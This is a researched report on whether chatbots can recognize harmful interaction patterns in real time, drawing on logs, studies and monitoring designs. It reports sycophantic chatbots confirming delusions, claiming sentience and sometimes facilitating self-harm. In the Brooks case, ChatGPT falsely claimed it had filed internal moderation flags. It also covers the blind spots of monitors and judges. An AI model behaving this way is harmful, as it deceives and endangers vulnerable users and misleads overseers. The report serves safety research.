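# Can deployed chatbots recognize their own harmful interaction patterns in real time?

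## What a chatbot would have to notice, and which parts of the system could notice it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Most people use them for practical work such as writing and programming, but some also turn to them for advice, company or comfort. Since 2024, journalists, lawyers and researchers have described cases where conversations of this second kind ended badly, with users who withdrew from other people, became convinced that they had made impossible discoveries, or killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot. Developers now train their models to handle such conversations more carefully, and add software that checks for warning signs.

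Much of this harm builds up gradually. A *turn* is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot, and a *session* is one continuous conversation. An *interaction pattern* recurs over several turns and may not show in any single one. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request based on that request alone, but to recognize a harmful pattern, some part of the system has to connect several turns. For the user to benefit, this has to happen during the session.

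### Three harmful patterns

*Emotional dependence* is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls this "emotional reliance" and gives the example of a user who likes talking to AIs "more than real people". OpenAI trains ChatGPT to reply warmly, but to present itself as an addition to other people and ask what makes these conversations feel easier. Suppose the chatbot instead says it treasures these talks too and few people would understand the user so well. The next evening, the user cancels dinner with a friend to keep chatting. No single message looks alarming, and the damage happens mostly outside the chat.

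In a *delusional spiral*, a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's statements of a false belief with growing certainty. Suppose a man asks whether a pattern he noticed in some physics formulas could mean anything, and the chatbot calls it a striking idea. He asks whether it might be a new law of nature, and the chatbot replies that few people would have seen it. Thirty turns later, they are drafting a letter to a space agency. *Sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful to them, drives the exchange. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery, had no history of mental illness. According to Fortune (2025), he spiralled into paranoia for around three weeks and broke free with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

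In the remaining pattern, the chatbot overlooks a vulnerable user's distress or makes it worse. Suppose a woman mentions early in a session that she has stopped sleeping and no longer sees the point of things. An hour later she asks for help writing a cheerful notice to find her dog a new home, and the chatbot simply writes it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. Sometimes the chat contains evidence that nobody else has. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

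### The user's state, the chatbot's conduct and the exchange between them

A detector can look for signs that the user is suicidal, manic or isolated. It can look for faults in the chatbot's conduct, such as flattery, a claim to be conscious, or *drift*, which is a gradual departure during a session from the behavior the developer trained. Or it can look for a pattern that exists only in the interaction between the two. For example, mutual encouragement is normal in a brainstorm, but it becomes a spiral when each side keeps treating the other's last message as confirmation.

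User distress and harmful replies do not always occur together. A chatbot may respond very well to a suicidal user, or dangerously flatter someone who is calm. OpenAI's October 2025 post therefore reports users who show signs of distress separately from replies that fall short of the company's rules. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the faulty replies by 65% to 80%, but that estimate does not measure whether fewer users were in distress.

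Confusing the targets can also produce an alarm for the wrong reason. OpenAI's Alignment Blog gives examples from a model that reviews chats for breaches of the company's rules. In one, a user asked the assistant to reword a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but then complied and wrote a polished version. That is a fault in the assistant's conduct, and it is visible only when the turns are read together. But the reviewing model flagged the chat because the draft message mentioned distress, which it treated as a sign that the user might be in trouble.

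A system can also notice a problem without acting on it. A model that can correctly describe a user as distressed may still reply as before, and a monitor's alarm changes nothing unless the developer has arranged a response to it.

### What each part of a deployed chatbot can see

A product like ChatGPT consists of more than the model that writes the replies, and its parts have access to very different information.

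The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The operator can use it to tell the model to watch for signs of mania or to avoid claiming feelings. But the operator writes it before the session begins, so it contains nothing about how the session is going.

The replying model generates each reply from the system prompt and the session so far. Up to the limit on how much text it can process at once, it therefore has the fullest record of the session while a different reply could still help. It has no access to the user's life outside the chat, or to earlier sessions unless a memory feature copies something from them. Another difficulty is that its own earlier replies, including any bad ones, are part of the text it is continuing.

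The replying model may also have no way to alert anyone else, so its claim to have done so is not evidence that it did. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes how Brooks, after realizing that his discovery was false, told ChatGPT that he needed to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, then repeatedly assured him that it had. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the logs, that ChatGPT could not do this.

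A *monitor* is any component, other than the model writing the replies, that checks a conversation for warning signs. Many monitors are *classifiers*, models that assign a text to a category, such as "possible suicidal intent" or "none". A small classifier needs little enough computation to run on every message. An *LLM judge* is a full language model instructed to rate a message or conversation against a written definition. It needs more computation, but it can apply a complex definition, such as "the assistant dismisses evidence against the user's theory". A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) instead of the text.

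What a monitor can detect depends on how much of the conversation its designers give it. Anthropic acknowledged in January 2026 that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and might miss behaviour that emerges over time. OpenAI's May 2026 post describes a separate model that writes short notes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use in rare, serious cases. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but the post does not list emotional dependence or delusional spirals among its scenarios.

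Product features can use facts that may never appear in the conversation's text, such as the length of the session, the time of day, or whether the account belongs to a teenager. ChatGPT, for example, reminds users to take a break during long sessions. These signals are crude, since a user may have a long session just because they are programming for work.

Human reviewers bring judgement about context that software lacks, but they usually arrive late and see only a small selection of chats. OpenAI (2025) says parents may be notified when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Reviewers also find mainly what their employer asks them to look for. Khaleej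 Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while disturbing conversations were multiplying, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found other reviewers reading ChatGPT users' prompts for a different purpose, to improve OpenAI's models.

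### Watching a session and reading its log

Most of what researchers know about these patterns comes from reading logs afterwards, which is easier than detecting the patterns during a session. Someone with a finished log knows how the conversation ended. They can go back to the turn where it began to go wrong, run a compute-intensive model over every message, and ask colleagues to check the result. A live detector has only the turns so far, and at every turn it must classify an enthusiastic conversation about physics as a hobby or the start of a harmful spiral within seconds.

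Some of the clearest evidence also comes too late to help. A user who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" leaves little doubt that the exchange was harmful, but has usually already sent the message or ended the relationship. The studies that follow therefore establish what there is to detect, but do not measure how early a live system could detect it.

### What the logs of harmed users contain

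*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, some of whom were reached through a support group. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, which was a condition for inclusion. Where the logs recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, with some GPT-5, so the findings concern models that OpenAI has since replaced.

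The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, with positive and negative examples. An LLM judge, a version of Google's Gemini 3, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fit from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least seven to count as a match, while those concerning harm and a few others required at least nine.

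To check the judge, the researchers labelled 560 messages by hand, with three people labelling each message. Half of the messages were drawn at random, and the other half were messages the judge had flagged as matches. In the random half, the human majority found 25 real matches. The judge caught 19 of them, so its *recall*, the share of real cases a detector catches, was 76%, and its *false negative rate*, the share it misses, was 24%. It also raised 30 false alarms, so its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, was 39% (19 of 49). Recall over all 560 messages was 96%, but that figure includes the half that the judge had itself selected. The random-draw figures are rough because they rest on only 25 real cases, but they are more relevant to anyone who wants to run such a judge on unselected traffic.

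Six chatbot behaviours turned up at least five times in every participant's logs:

- affirming or encouraging the user (65% of chatbot messages, averaged over participants)
- bringing in themes of awakening, emergence or consciousness (42%)
- ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation (38%)
- misrepresenting what the chatbot is able to do (37%)
- restating the user's words to signal understanding (36%)
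- endorsing a delusional belief (29%)

In the hand-checked sample, people agreed with 13 of the judge's 14 flags for awakening and consciousness, but with only 4 of 13 for grand significance and 5 of 14 for misrepresented ability. The true rates for those last two may therefore be much lower. At the same threshold, the logs of 18 of the 19 participants contained chatbot messages that claimed or implied sentience.

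Chatbots endorsed delusional beliefs in 29% of their messages, while users expressed them in about 16% of theirs. A detector that examined only the user's messages would therefore miss much of the problem. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

Moore and colleagues then asked which messages preceded long conversations. For each code, they fitted a regression that predicted the logarithm of the number of messages remaining from whether the code was present, controlling for how far through the conversation the message came. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These are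 correlations, so romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, or people who are going to stay for hours may be more likely to reach romantic talk. A live monitor could not repeat the calculation, because nobody knows how far through a conversation a message is until the conversation ends. Length alone is a poor guide in any case, since the longest conversation had 5,067 messages but the median had 14.

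The logs also show the chatbot mishandling vulnerable users. The researchers manually confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One participant's log contained all three patterns. This person was in love with the chatbot, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

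The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, and affirmation and restatement are common in harmless chats too. The researchers therefore warn against using their codes to sort delusional conversations from ordinary ones. They suggest real-time monitoring as a possible use, but say that avoiding many false positives remains a challenge.

### What a week of ordinary traffic contains

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, approached the matter from the other end, with about 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Their subject was *disempowerment*, which they divided into three distortions:

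- *Reality distortion*: the user's beliefs become less accurate. In a severe case the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot, for instance by asking it to rule on whether they are a good person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to a partner, and sends the chatbot's words as they stand.

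A transcript seldom shows what a person values or did next, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability. The scheme therefore rates the user's state separately from what happens in the conversation. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the roughly 110,000 that remained.

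Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The corresponding rates were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. They rated each conversation separately, so they could not track dependence that grew over weeks of short chats.

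The reliability of these rates depends on the raters. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus matched those 350 ratings exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because on a four-level scale a guess of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the Haiku filter discarded about 12% of those in which the full classifiers found moderate or severe distortion potential. That test compared one model with another, so it cannot reveal cases that both missed. The rates are best read as orders of magnitude, and the researchers say they are not highly precise.

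In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the distortion escalated as the user sought confirmation, received it and built on it. Distortion of value judgements and of actions mostly stayed level, as users came back repeatedly for another verdict or script. This difference is the most useful finding for designing a detector, because an alarm that responds to escalation would suit delusional spirals but would tend to miss people who steadily hand over their decisions.

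### Why user ratings cannot serve as the alarm

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot companies already collect may be a poor warning signal. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sober reply. But if users had found these conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have shown some sign of it.

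Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the chatbot's words or judgements and regretted it, but by then the harm had happened. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, as one would expect, since people who have come to believe in a conspiracy are grateful to whoever confirmed it. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting delusional spirals. Treating praise as a warning sign would work no better, because users also praise good help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

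Developers steer a chatbot's training with *preference models*, which predict the reply that people would favour. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among 32 candidate replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers. Choosing by its scores did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

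### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. They describe the state of users and leave open how the chatbot treated them.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

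In the suicide row, the figure for users counts only explicit indicators, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. Some users fall into more than one row. Based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive reported that month, the percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* accordingly referred to millions of people a week. The May 2026 post on context in sensitive conversations gave no new estimates.

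Detectors produced these numbers, and OpenAI cautions that when events are this rare, small differences in method can change the result considerably. The *base rate*, meaning how common real cases are in the traffic examined, also limits how useful any alarm can be. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

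## Whether a model can judge its own conduct

A developer could tell the model that writes the replies to check, every few turns, whether it has been flattering the user or helping to build up a false belief. This would take little extra computation because the model already processes the whole session. Language models are fairly good at finding such faults in a transcript they are given, but they can miss the same faults in a conversation they are taking part in.

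### Three tests of self-recognition

Self-recognition can mean any of three abilities, listed here from the easiest to the hardest:

- *Fresh-session judgement*: a model receives a finished transcript in a new session, with an instruction to look for faults. Even if the same model wrote the replies, it now processes them as a document.
- *Same-session question*: during the conversation, someone asks the model about its conduct so far, for example whether it is just telling the user what he wants to hear. The model has to answer directly after many replies of its own that took the user's theory for granted.
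- *Unprompted noticing*: nobody asks. The model has to raise the problem itself while the user wants something else, such as the next paragraph of a letter to a space agency.

Asking a model about its conduct reveals that something may be wrong and what kind of problem to look for. A deployed chatbot would most often need to notice problems unprompted, without that hint, since a user who is sure of a discovery has little reason to ask. Allan Brooks, the ChatGPT user who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough, did ask, and his case shows how much the three abilities can differ.

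### The Allan Brooks case

The New York Times analysed Brooks's log in August 2025, and DT Next reprinted the report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The conversation began with a question about the number pi and took up 300 hours over 21 days. Eight hours in, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Late in the three weeks, puzzled that no expert had answered his messages, he asked whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination. ChatGPT answered that "the work is sound." The question about delusion concerned Brooks himself and the one about hallucination concerned the chatbot's conduct, and ChatGPT answered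 both inaccurately.

Brooks then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. The Times attributes the difference to Gemini having received the whole fantastical scenario in one message instead of helping to build it piece by piece.

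An experiment by the newspaper supports that explanation. Its reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the log and had each model write the next reply, a method known as prefilling. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. So Gemini, which had rejected the theory when Brooks presented it fresh, went along with it when earlier replies had already endorsed it. The comparison is informal, because Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, and he asked it for a verdict, while the reporters only asked for a next reply. But the failure does not require weeks of conversation, since fewer than 20 messages were enough to produce it.

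ChatGPT eventually conceded after Brooks confronted it with Gemini's answer and argued at some length. This is weak evidence of self-recognition. By then Brooks no longer believed in the theory, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user would have conceded whether or not it could detect its own errors. It then immediately and falsely assured him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that reprints long passages of Steven Adler's essay on the case, shows that these assurances were elaborate. When Brooks doubted that any report existed, ChatGPT replied that his distressed language "automatically triggers a critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT answered that multiple critical flags had been submitted.

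Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT could not see whether automatic systems had flagged the chat, so it had no basis for any of these statements. They were still convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, told Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that he began to wonder whether the company had added the ability since he left.

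ChatGPT was just as late to respond to Brooks's own distress. The Times found that the chatbot recognized it only after he had stopped believing the illusion and wrote that the experience had made his "mental health 2000x worse". It then suggested professional help and gave him the number of a suicide hotline.

Yet ChatGPT's messages to Brooks contained warning signs. Adler ran them through a set of classifiers that OpenAI had built with the MIT Media Lab for research on emotional uses of chatbots. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". These labels were not checked by hand, and Moore and colleagues' hand checks showed that an automated judge can badly overcount grandiose flattery. But even if half the agreement labels were wrong, more than two in five messages would still show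 unwavering agreement. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the tools to detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

### How well models judge a finished transcript

More systematic studies confirm that models can do fresh-session judgement reasonably well. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had a language model score replies from 1 to 5 for several kinds of sycophancy, then compared its scores with the majority vote of human labellers. A randomly chosen reply that people had labelled sycophantic scored higher than a randomly chosen reply that they had not about 79% to 87% of the time, depending on the kind of sycophancy. That is much better than chance, but far from good enough to act on a single flag.

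OpenAI relies on this ability when it has AI judges review ChatGPT conversations for breaches of its rules. It chooses where to look by searching for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, which are about twice as likely as others to contain a breach. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults the judges found. The search method suits conversations that annoy people, but it would help less with a delusional spiral, where the user's mood may keep improving until the belief collapses.

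### Whether the judge shares the fault

A chatbot that flatters users does so because of how its developer trained it, and the same training may lead it to rate flattery as good conduct. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found evidence of this kind of bias when it had language models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer does very little to change the bias, which was only about 8% lower when the researchers revealed this information. Judges therefore seem to favour something in the answers themselves, so a developer could not remove the bias by taking the model's name off a transcript.

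A second model's agreement may not be strong evidence either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their actual output, some by language models and some by people. The language models' ratings agreed with the self-descriptions more closely than the human ratings did. Averaging the ratings of several judge models does not correct a bias they all share. If a chatbot denies flattering a user and a second model confirms the denial, both may be making the same mistake.

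*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier work overstated self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to favor their own answers. A judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer only because it judges that problem poorly, and would have picked another model's wrong answer just as readily. After the researchers corrected for this, only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. But those examples accounted for almost 90% of the measured self-preference, so most of the bias remained.

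*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against the doubt that a model can judge its own conduct. The study simulated 4,200 conversations between distressed users and six chatbots, and used a language model to rate the replies. The judge was a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and one of the six chatbots was the ordinary version of the same model. If this shared origin made the judge miss faults, it should have rated the Qwen chatbot leniently. Instead, it found that the Qwen chatbot confirmed users' delusions in more than half of its turns with delusional users, among the worst results of the six. The judge's safety ratings also agreed well with those of human annotators, at 0.72 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other judge models led to the same conclusions.

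The two versions of Qwen are not identical, and only the judge had its reasoning switched on. Still, this is the clearest sign that judging and conversing are separate skills, since a model can identify collusion with a delusion in a transcript even when a closely related model colludes in conversation. The doubt about whether a judge can spot faults it shares with the model it judges therefore applies more strongly to taste and quality, where judges favour their own style, than to gross faults with a clear written definition.

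### Asking a model in the middle of a session

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have interrupted a conversation to ask a model whether it was being sycophantic or fostering dependence, and compared its answer with human ratings of its conduct. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions* had models state their assumptions alongside each reply in simulated 20-turn delusional conversations, but it did not ask them to identify faults in their own conduct. Aquilina and colleagues came closest, but their question was about the user.

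Researchers built 30 fictional users from features of 40 real cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. A separate language model played each user through 16 exchanges, in which the user's distress rose from none to a final stage with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each user had two versions, one with a delusional belief and one with the same distress but no delusion. The delusions included beliefs that the user had a romantic or emotional bond with an AI, that an AI was sentient, and that the user had a spiritual mission.

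Without any special prompting, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41% to 61%. Some of the open-weight models were capable of better. OLMo-3-7B, for instance, pointed the user to help at least once during the final stage in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one.

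In another version of the experiment, each model had to assess the user's distress before replying. During the final stage, the models identified moderate distress in at least 88% of the delusional users' turns, nearly the same rate as for users without delusions. But they failed to act on the delusional users' distress. The assessment reduced replies that enabled harm only in the conversations without a delusion.

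Asking about delusional beliefs worked better, provided that the model also wrote itself a recommendation on how to reply. With this combination, models confirmed delusions less, but the improvement depended on the model detecting the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress. Asking the model to summarize the conversation first seemed to make matters worse. The researchers suspect that this was because the summary repeated the delusion.

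In these results, the longer a chatbot went on accepting the user's premise without challenge, the less likely it was to intervene. Emotional warmth by itself did not explain why models failed delusional users in particular. When a model checks its own conduct, "Have I accepted a claim that I have no evidence for?" may therefore be a more useful question than "Have I been too agreeable?", though nobody has compared the two. The users were simulated, and their conversations ran to 16 exchanges, which is short compared with those of people like Brooks. The researchers also left GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 out of the self-assessment tests because those models did so well, so the findings about what to ask come entirely from weaker models.

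### What models report about themselves

Other researchers have asked models about their conduct in general, outside any particular conversation. Two studies from 2026 reach conclusions that look opposed.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained some copies of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 samples of insecure code. They did this to induce *emergent misalignment*, the effect by which such narrow training can make a model broadly harmful. They then trained the same copies on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

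At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse or dangerous advice, and kept the worst of ten replies to each. Separately, the models rated themselves on traits such as harmfulness and honesty, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Models | Harmfulness of replies | Self-assessed harmfulness |
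|---|---|---|
| Trivia, after harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, after repair | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code, after harmful training | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code, after repair | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. Across all 15 models, self-assessment and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is the best evidence that a self-report can track real misconduct. But the repaired trivia models' self-assessments fell most of the way back to normal while their replies were still fairly harmful, especially in the two smaller sizes. Anyone relying on the self-reports would have declared these models safe too early.

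In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave models the harder task of predicting how their behaviour would vary between situations, across nine sets of tests. The twelve entries came from six companies and institutes. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. In the sycophancy test, a model first predicted how often it would abandon correct exam answers when a user objected, for each of many academic subjects. The researchers then ran those exchanges and counted how often it gave in.

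When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their actual behaviour (0.04 on average). On sycophancy, models almost always denied that they would give in. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. Showing models the exact test questions raised the average correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. The frontier models were not detectably better than the small ones at predicting their own behaviour.

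Asking models about "you" did change the level of their answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of AI agents in general. So a chatbot's assurance that it would not flatter anyone is likely to be both generic and too favourable.

The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models whose whole character had changed, while Blandfort and Pawar looked for differences between situations within an ordinary model. Sycophancy in a deployed chatbot is closer to what Blandfort and Pawar studied, because it varies with the topic, the user and the length of the session while the model's weights stay the same. But giving way on an exam question is very different from telling a lonely person that nobody else understands them, and neither study included a conversation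 with a vulnerable user.

One result from *Strangers to Themselves* is relevant to a live session, where the model can consult a record of its own replies. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their past behaviour, the correlation of their predictions rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The record was useful, but having produced it gave a model no advantage. If the same holds for conversations, a developer would gain little by asking the replying model to judge its own conduct instead of asking a separate model that has not been agreeing with the user.

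### Whether a self-report reflects anything inside the model

When a chatbot explains why it flattered someone, it may just be producing the kind of explanation that people give in its training text. ChatGPT's fluent, specific report on its own moderation flags was made up. Even the result of Vaugrante and colleagues can be read this way, since a model whose training made it act like a villain might call itself harmful because villains talk that way.

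The best evidence that a model's self-reports can be based on its internal state comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed accordingly. He recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text, which left a pattern of numbers representing "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In successful trials, the model immediately reported an injected thought and described it as something like loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

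Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when he injected the pattern at the right depth and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that false alarms were close to zero and describes later work by other teams. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect such injections with up to 95.5% accuracy, so the low default rate is not a fixed limit. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the effect in open models but examined a more modest explanation, that a model only registers its input as unusual given its altered state. Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name of the concept are verified, and that the model may invent the rest of its description.

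In another experiment, more relevant to conduct, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation as though Claude had written it. In the next turn, Claude called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intended. Claude evidently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had written the word. This ability would not help with a delusional spiral, because the model does write the flattering replies itself, so a check for foreign words would pass all of them.

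Lindsey defines introspection to exclude cases where a model works out its own state by reading its earlier replies, though he calls that ability useful in practice. This ability matters most for recognizing harmful interaction patterns, because the evidence is in the conversation. For example, a chatbot could see from its replies that it has praised every idea for thirty turns, without access to its inner workings.

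Internal signals might still reveal something that a model's answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When asked, the model almost always denied the injections, reporting only 0.3% of them. Yet its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers before the output. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the reported share to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's denial can therefore depend on the framing of the question, even when the information is present in its activations.

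## Whether a model changes course once a conversation has gone wrong

Recognizing a problem helps the user only if the next reply is different. A chatbot that has spent thirty turns encouraging a theory must contradict most of what it has written to give a better reply. Recent models often change course when a user talks openly about suicide, but they are much less reliable at recovering from their own flattery.

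### Why recovery is hard

A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies treated the user as a great physicist, another reply that does the same fits the pattern best, and nothing in the text marks the earlier ones as mistakes.

Aquilina and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in a link between accepting a user's premise and failing to intervene. For delusional users, the correlation between runs of accepted premises and suggestions of outside help was −0.44, but for users with the same distress and no delusion it was slightly positive (+0.26). The researchers suggest that each unchallenged claim adds to a "narrative debt" that makes a later challenge harder. But the correlation alone cannot establish that the earlier replies caused the later ones, because a model that handles delusions badly would both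 accept more claims and suggest help less often.

A more direct test is prefilling, which the New York Times reporters used when they had other models continue Brooks's conversation. Anthropic explains that the model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes changing direction "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving". Prefilling measures how well a model recovers from a bad conversation. It does not measure how often the model would get into one, because the earlier replies usually come from an older model and the model under test might never have written them.

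### Anthropic's prefilling tests

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for two sets of real conversations that users had shared through the Feedback button. The first set contained conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. The second was a broad selection of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. The table compares these results with two easier tests. Figures are percentages of appropriate replies or conversations, and a dash means Anthropic gave no figure.

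| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 98.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 97.2 |
| Conversation of several turns about suicide or self-harm | 86 | 78 | – | 56 |
| Prefilled conversation about suicide, self-harm or similar | 91 | 73 | – | 36 |
| Prefilled conversation with possible sycophancy | 10 | 16.5 | 37 | – |

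The single-message test hardly distinguishes between the models. Opus 4.1, the oldest of the four, passed it 97% of the time but recovered in only 36% of the prefilled conversations, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed this weakness.

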